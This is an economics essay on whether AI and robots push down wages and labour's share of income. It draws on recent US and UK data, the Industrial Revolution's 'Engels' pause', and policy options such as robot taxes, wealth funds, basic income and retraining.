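These results come from a simulation, and nobody had a good estimate of *σ*₂ for the robots in question. Fitting the model to American data up to 2013 gave about 2.1, which is high enough for wages to fall if *σ*₁ is 0.5. But published estimates of *σ*₁ run from 0.4 to 1.2, and if it is 1, *σ*₂ would have to exceed about 2.9 for wages to fall, so they would rise from the start. I have more confidence in the falling labour share, which requires only that *σ*₂ be above 1. The model also has a single product,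 so it leaves out the possibility that some goods become cheaper relative to others, which Caselli and Manning's more optimistic result depends on.

An earlier IMF article (2016) makes the same point as Lewis, that the owners would buy the robots' output, and adds that in the short run the owners' extra investment more than makes up for any fall in consumption. In this model, robots make workers poorer without causing the collapse in spending that CitriniResearch described.

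### The labour share since 2000

In the United States the labour share has fallen a long way. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9% for early 2000. It was down to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, which Fortune (2026) reported as the lowest since the series began in 1947. The latest official level is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. For the share to return to its level of 2000 with output unchanged, pay would have to be 21% higher. (The figure for 2000 comes from a 2017 publication, so later revisions may have changed it a little.)

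The share probably fell again in the third quarter. FRED's *Business Sector*, a page of official data, shows a closely related series falling at an annual rate of 2.9%. That is a percentage of the share itself, so the drop over the quarter was about 0.4 of a percentage point.

A different official measure made headlines in December. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers look set to receive less than half of national income for 2026 as a whole, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929. This measure counts employees' pay and benefits but not self-employed people's earnings, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% doesn't show a sudden drop.

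AI can't have caused much of the long decline in workers' share of income, because about 10 of the 11 points had gone by the third quarter of 2025. A report on GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks that even the recent productivity gains mostly predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). But he attributes those gains partly to a decade of automation, and Elliott was writing about machines in general. *Without the right policies, automation risks the transfer of income*, from the left-leaning British think tank IPPR, cites OECD research that attributes at least half of the decline in advanced economies over four decades to technology.

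The past year looks more like the stronger form of his claim. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. Daco put real pay growth at zero or slightly below in the second quarter. If productivity rises by 2.1% and real pay doesn't change, a labor share of 53.8% falls to 52.7%, which is close to the published figures, and workers get none of the gain. But Daco also says oil had pushed up consumer prices, so some of what workers lost went to oil producers rather than to the owners of the machines.

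The evidence for Britain is harder to interpret. Real pay was barely growing in early 2026, so the labour share should have fallen if output per worker grew any faster. But the standard definition, set out in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, counts employers' social contributions as workers' compensation. When the government raised employers' national insurance, it therefore raised measured compensation without raising workers' pay. The labour share could hold steady while workers felt no better off. The loss of low-paid shop jobs also raises average pay and average productivity without anyone getting a rise.

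### Who profits from AI?

AI could hold down wages without replacing workers. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that spending on AI is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory that costs the same, so demand for labour falls. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. This is closer to Elliott's view in 2017 than to his view in 2026.

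Berg and colleagues' model has a similar phase. Investment in robots draws money away from traditional capital, which shrinks by 4% in the first five years and doesn't recover until year fourteen. Whether traditional capital would also recover from a shift of investment into data centres depends on whether investors go back to building things that need people.

So far the companies that develop AI aren't obviously the ones making the money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567m, about 3% of revenue (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). Its net loss was $23.3bn, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Such a charge usually means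 that the shares have become more valuable, so it can be a sign that investors are doing well.

Running a chatbot is a different kind of business from the one Elliott described in 2016. An app can serve another user for almost nothing, but every answer from a chatbot uses computing power. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895bn of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The money will go to companies that own data centres and make chips, and then to their suppliers and staff. Some of those companies are tech giants, so Elliott may still be right about who gains, but they will earn the money by renting out expensive equipment, which is a harder way to profit than running an app.

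Users gain too. Anthropic's customers paid slightly less in total than the company spent, so investors subsidised them that quarter. If competition keeps prices low, much of the benefit will go to people who use AI, including workers who use it at home. The labour share doesn't capture this benefit when the service is free or costs much less than it is worth to the user, and it doesn't capture any harm either. The World Bank cited a 2017 survey in which two-thirds of EU citizens expected technology to improve their quality of life, but that was long before ChatGPT, and the survey didn't put a value on the improvement.

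The income that goes to owners is divided very unequally. Krugman objects to a simple story of workers against capitalists because capitalists differ enormously, and he argues that a falling labour share mostly enriches a small class of very wealthy people, who also gain political power. In Andrew Leigh's November 2026 survey, the biggest gains also go to capital. The IMF model can't show how gains are divided among owners, because it has one representative capitalist and workers who own nothing. In reality, a nurse with a pension owns a tiny share of a chipmaker, but even if the chipmaker's profits double, the extra pension is unlikely to make up for years of flat pay.

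## How did workers come to share in the Industrial Revolution, and what would Elliott do now?

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke into workshops in the 1810s, mostly at night, and smashed the machines that threatened their trades. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, most were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades that once had some legal protection, and they believed this entitled them to a living. They never numbered more than a few thousand, in an industry that employed up to a million people. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence.

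In his August 2017 column, Elliott wrote that the Luddites "were wrong", because better-paid work followed. National Review replied that this argument leaves out Engels' pause, the decades when real wages stagnated. On this view, the Luddites were broadly right about their own and their children's prospects, but wrong about their grandchildren's.

Elliott had already written in *Fourth Industrial Revolution Brings Promise & Peril for Humanity* that early industrialisation polarised income and wealth. In February 2023 he went further and claimed that all three earlier industrial revolutions had at first raised inequality and cut labour's share of income. That is hard to reconcile with the 2017 verdict. If the first few decades usually go badly for workers, a 30-year-old weaver had good reason to expect to lose from the new machines.

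### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compares the growth of output per worker in Britain with the growth of real wages:

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Friedrich Engels published his account of workers' misery in 1845, roughly when the pause was ending.

Some workers did far worse than the average. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that handloom weavers in the cotton industry earned 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820. Factory workers earned around 120 pence throughout, so a weaver went from earning twice as much as a factory hand to earning less. (Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so weavers' buying power dropped by less than this.)

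A generation earlier, workers displaced by machines had fared better. Spinning machines put people who spun at home out of work, but they also made yarn cheap and plentiful, and many spinners became weavers. The power looms that followed could each make as much cloth as 10 to 20 handweavers, and they created few factory jobs. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that it could.

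Allen's explanation for the pause, and for its end, goes like this:

1. The new technology made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% a year in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th.
2. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, while workers had little to save.
3. Building up enough capital took decades. Allen's figures imply that capital per worker grew by only about 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830, when real wages didn't grow at all, and by about 1.1% a year over the next thirty years.
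4. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages rose in line with output per worker.

This is close to what happens in the IMF's robot economy, where the owners' investment eventually raises wages.

Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was much milder. He points out that to measure living standards you adjust wages using the prices of things workers buy, but to measure labour's share you use the prices of things the economy makes. These diverged because Britain made a great deal of cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food. Using the prices of what the economy made, labour's share rises from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's data it falls to 44.4%.

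In Crafts's figures, profits did rise from 17.2% of income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners. There also wasn't much growth to share. In the fifty years to 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9% and the buying power of wages by 11.6%.

Crafts is more convincing on labour's share, because he had newer data and Allen, lacking the right price index, had to use the wrong one. But a Luddite would have cared about what his wages could buy, and both economists find a lag there. So the National Review's reply to Elliott mostly holds up, while Elliott's later claim about labour's share looks doubtful even for the first industrial revolution.

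### The second and third revolutions

Elliott dates the second revolution from the late 19th century, with electricity, the internal combustion engine and the aeroplane. British workers seem to have done well in its early years. By Allen's figures, real wages grew by 1.61% a year between 1860 and 1900 while output per worker grew by 1.03%, and labour's share peaked around 1900. It slipped in the decade before the First World War, so the claim could still hold if the period is taken to start in 1900. Labour's share also doesn't measure how unequal pay was among workers, so Elliott may still be right about inequality.

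The third revolution, which Elliott dates from the 1960s, brought computers and later the internet. The evidence on inequality supports him, at least in America. Knowable Magazine cites figures showing that, after inflation, incomes in the top group of US households rose by 165% between 1981 and 2021, compared with 38% in the bottom group. But Elliott also said that revolutions cut labour's share *at first*, and this one did so late. Most of the fall in the American labour share came after 2000, some forty years in, after unions had weakened and trade with China had taken off.

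### What ended the pause?

In 2016 Elliott argued that workers came to share in the Industrial Revolution through political change. The hardship of early industrialisation led to democracy, trade unions, progressive taxation and social safety nets, which countries built between 1850 and 1950. These protected people from disruption and created a mass market for the radios and vacuum cleaners of the second industrial revolution. But over the previous four decades, he wrote, governments had made welfare less generous and taxes less progressive, and rich lobbyists had come to dominate politics.

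The dates don't fit this theory well. Real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, but most working-class men in towns couldn't vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Some reforms came earlier. Manchester got its first MPs after 1832, and the Factory Act of 1833 brought in inspectors to enforce limits on child labour. In the 1840s, Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. This probably raised real wages directly, but it was a free-trade measure and isn't on Elliott's list.

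The size of the rise is a bigger problem. On Allen's figures, workers received about half of national income around the middle of the century. Giving them *all* of it would have roughly doubled their pay, but by 1900 their pay had more than doubled. If wages had kept up with output per worker from 1840, they would have risen by 90%. They actually rose by 123%, which left them about 17% higher, and cheap American grain may explain part of the difference.

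However, Allen's model assumes that employers pay workers whatever an extra worker adds to output, so unions can't affect wages in it. The model fits the history well without them, which suggests that they weren't essential to the recovery, but it can't show that they made no difference. Wages also don't include much of what Elliott's institutions provided, such as pensions and schools. Investment and productivity probably produced most of the rise in pay before 1900, while politics seems to have mattered more for people who were old, ill or out of work.

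If profits paid for the investment that ended the pause, heavy taxes on profits might have prolonged the pause. That worry is weaker now, because a company with a good project can borrow from savers all over the world, whereas a Lancashire mill owner relied largely on his own profits. But it is still a reason to ask whether each remedy would discourage investment, as Elliott does about a robot tax.

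### Taxing robots

Elliott rejected a robot tax because Britain has too few robots. He put the number at 33 per 10,000 workers, compared with 93 in the US and 213 in Japan. IPPR's *Managing automation*, published in December 2017, also argues that Britain has too few robots. It found that a third of British companies had seen no rise in productivity since 2000, and it recommended that the government speed up automation.

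The latest figures are higher, but they aren't directly comparable. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives the industry's standard measure as industrial robots per 10,000 *manufacturing* employees. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* (November 2026) gives 323 for the US, 452 for Japan and a world average of 152. Food Manufacture's *UK lags behind on robot adoption* (2022) reported 101 for Britain, the lowest in the G7.

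Elliott's figure of 33 can't refer to all British workers, because that would mean over 100,000 robots, and British firms install only a few thousand a year. His figures must cover some part of industry, so the change from 33 to 101 doesn't mean that robot use tripled. But Britain was behind in both sets of figures.

There is some evidence that taxes affect how many robots firms buy. Industrial Technology's *Find out how to automate with robotics at MachineBuilding.Live* reports that British firms installed a record 3,800 robots in 2023, thanks to a temporary tax break for investment, and 2,500 the year after. Some firms probably bought early to get the tax break, but if a tax break brings purchases forward, a tax on robots would presumably delay some.

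Elliott's argument concerns factory robots, but the AI that worried him in 2026 was replacing office workers, and the statistics don't count software. A shortage of factory robots is therefore no reason to leave AI software untaxed. Employers also pay national insurance on wages but not on software subscriptions, so the tax system already favours automation. The government could correct this by cutting the tax on employing people, without having to define which software counts as a robot.

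### A citizens' wealth fund

Elliott is more favourable to a citizens' wealth fund, a publicly owned portfolio of assets that pays everyone a dividend. It directly addresses his complaint about ownership. IPPR reports that the richest tenth of British households own 77% of shares, while the median household in the poorer half has £400 of financial wealth. If profits grow at the expense of wages, a fund that owns shares can return some of those profits to the public.

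IPPR suggests several ways to pay for it:

- The government could put in the proceeds of asset sales, which official forecasters expected to raise about £54bn between 2017/18 and 2022/23.
- It could add wealth taxes, or revenue from selling radio spectrum.
- It could borrow, and hope that the fund earns more than the interest.
- It could impose a "scrip tax", which companies pay by issuing new shares to the fund instead of handing over cash. This dilutes existing shareholders but doesn't take working capital from the business.

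A cap on payouts would let the fund keep growing.

A useful dividend requires an enormous fund. IPPR says most such funds earn about 4.5% a year above inflation. At that rate, the £54bn would yield £2.4bn a year, or about £37 for each of Britain's 66 million people. Suppose the government also collected a scrip tax worth a tenth of the £55bn a year that IPPR expected from corporation tax, and reinvested everything for 25 years. The fund would then be worth about £410bn in today's money and could pay everyone about £280 a year, which wouldn't make up for losing a middle-class job.

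Asset sales also don't make the public richer, since the government would otherwise have used the money for something else, such as paying off debt. A British scrip tax would mostly collect shares in companies that owe British corporation tax, but the leading AI developers are American, and the fund would need cash to buy their shares. A future government might also abolish the fund. IPPR's precedent for the scrip tax is Sweden's wage-earner funds, which a centre-right government abolished in the early 1990s.

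IPPR also proposes compulsory profit-sharing, which France has required of firms with more than 50 employees since the 1960s. This could pay out much sooner, but only to people who still work for a profitable firm.

### Basic income or the ordinary welfare state?

Elliott has expressed qualified sympathy for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. One big advantage for his purposes is that people who lose a good job and take a worse one would still receive it, even though they get no unemployment benefit.

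The main objection is the cost. Even £100 a week, which isn't enough to live on, would cost £286bn a year if paid to about 55 million British adults. That is more than official forecasters expected corporation tax to raise in the five years from 2018/19. The net cost would be lower, because the payment would replace some benefits and richer people would pay much of it back in tax.

Trials can't settle whether a basic income would work. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They worked about six days more over a year than a comparison group and reported better wellbeing. That somewhat eases the fear that people would stop looking for work. But the payment was temporary, and nobody had to pay the higher taxes that a national scheme would need.

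Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that none of this calls for new ideas. Americans already go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year. Children, pensioners and carers don't earn wages either, and rich countries know how to support people without wages by taxing those who have income and providing generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, health care and education. If wealth becomes too concentrated, governments can tax particular industries or take more of the economy into social ownership, so Bruenig would have little objection to a wealth fund. He also doubts that AI companies will take a huge share of national income, because customers can easily switch between hundreds of competing models.

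Bruenig has a strong case on cost. Giving an extra £100 a week to Britain's roughly 1.7 million unemployed people would cost about £9bn a year, around a thirtieth of what the basic income would cost. The extra money would not help people who have moved into worse-paid work, but child allowances and free health care help them too.

The weak point is paying for the programmes. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, so if income moves from workers to owners, they will have to tax owners more just to keep existing programmes. Elliott complained in 2016 that politics had been moving in the opposite direction for forty years. He and Bruenig disagree less about what good policy is than about whether the existing political system can deliver it. The public may not want it, either. Bruenig cites a poll in which 54% of Americans thought the answer to AI unemployment was to create good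 jobs, and only 17% preferred direct income support.

Those respondents might agree with another of Elliott's points from 2016. He called it a "myth" that all would be well if governments shared out the proceeds of automation, perhaps through a citizen's income. He said redistribution was "only part of the story" and quoted Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, as saying the issue was also "what it is to be human". The warning is fair because a job gives people company and a reason to get up as well as a wage. But people can look for meaning more easily when they can pay the rent, and the warning doesn't suggest a policy.

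### Retraining and the three Rs

In 2023 Elliott summed up his programme as three Rs: regulation, retraining and redistribution. In 2026 they were reskilling, reindustrialisation and redistribution. Reskilling is much the same as retraining, so the main change is from regulation to reindustrialisation.

Elliott himself gives a good reason to doubt retraining. He points out that politicians promised it to people who lost their jobs to globalisation, and it never came. That is a little too strong for the United States, where a federal programme has since the 1960s retrained some workers who lost their jobs to imports. But it reached only a small fraction of them and stopped taking new applicants in 2022.

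The promise may have been so easy to break because globalisation's cheap imports benefit almost everybody a little and hurt a few people a lot. Transformer explains the Luddites' defeat in a similar way, saying that far more people wanted cheap cloth than made their living from expensive cloth. AI may be different, because it threatens lawyers, accountants and journalists, who have much more political influence than weavers or steelworkers did. They may be able to get help for themselves, but that help might not extend to supermarket cashiers.

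IPPR proposes a personal retraining allowance for people who lose their jobs, and for people with few qualifications in declining areas or industries. Even a generous allowance only helps if there is an occupation safe from automation to train for. The spinners who became weavers retrained successfully, but then the power loom mechanised weaving too. In CitriniResearch's pessimistic scenario, AI likewise keeps improving at the jobs that displaced people move into.

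It is odd that regulation dropped off Elliott's list just as AI became more powerful, though the list is only three words long and he may not have turned against it. The Factory Act of 1833 regulated how employers used people alongside machines without banning the machines. IPPR proposed something similar for AI, an authority modelled on Britain's regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research. The usual objection is that rules slow adoption, which matters more in a country that already adopts technology slowly.

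Reindustrialisation fits Elliott's worry about pay, because it would bring back some middle-paid jobs. But factories shed so many of those jobs in large part because productivity rose. A new British factory would have to compete with those in South Korea, which has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. To keep up, it would need the robots that Elliott says Britain lacks, and so would employ fewer people.
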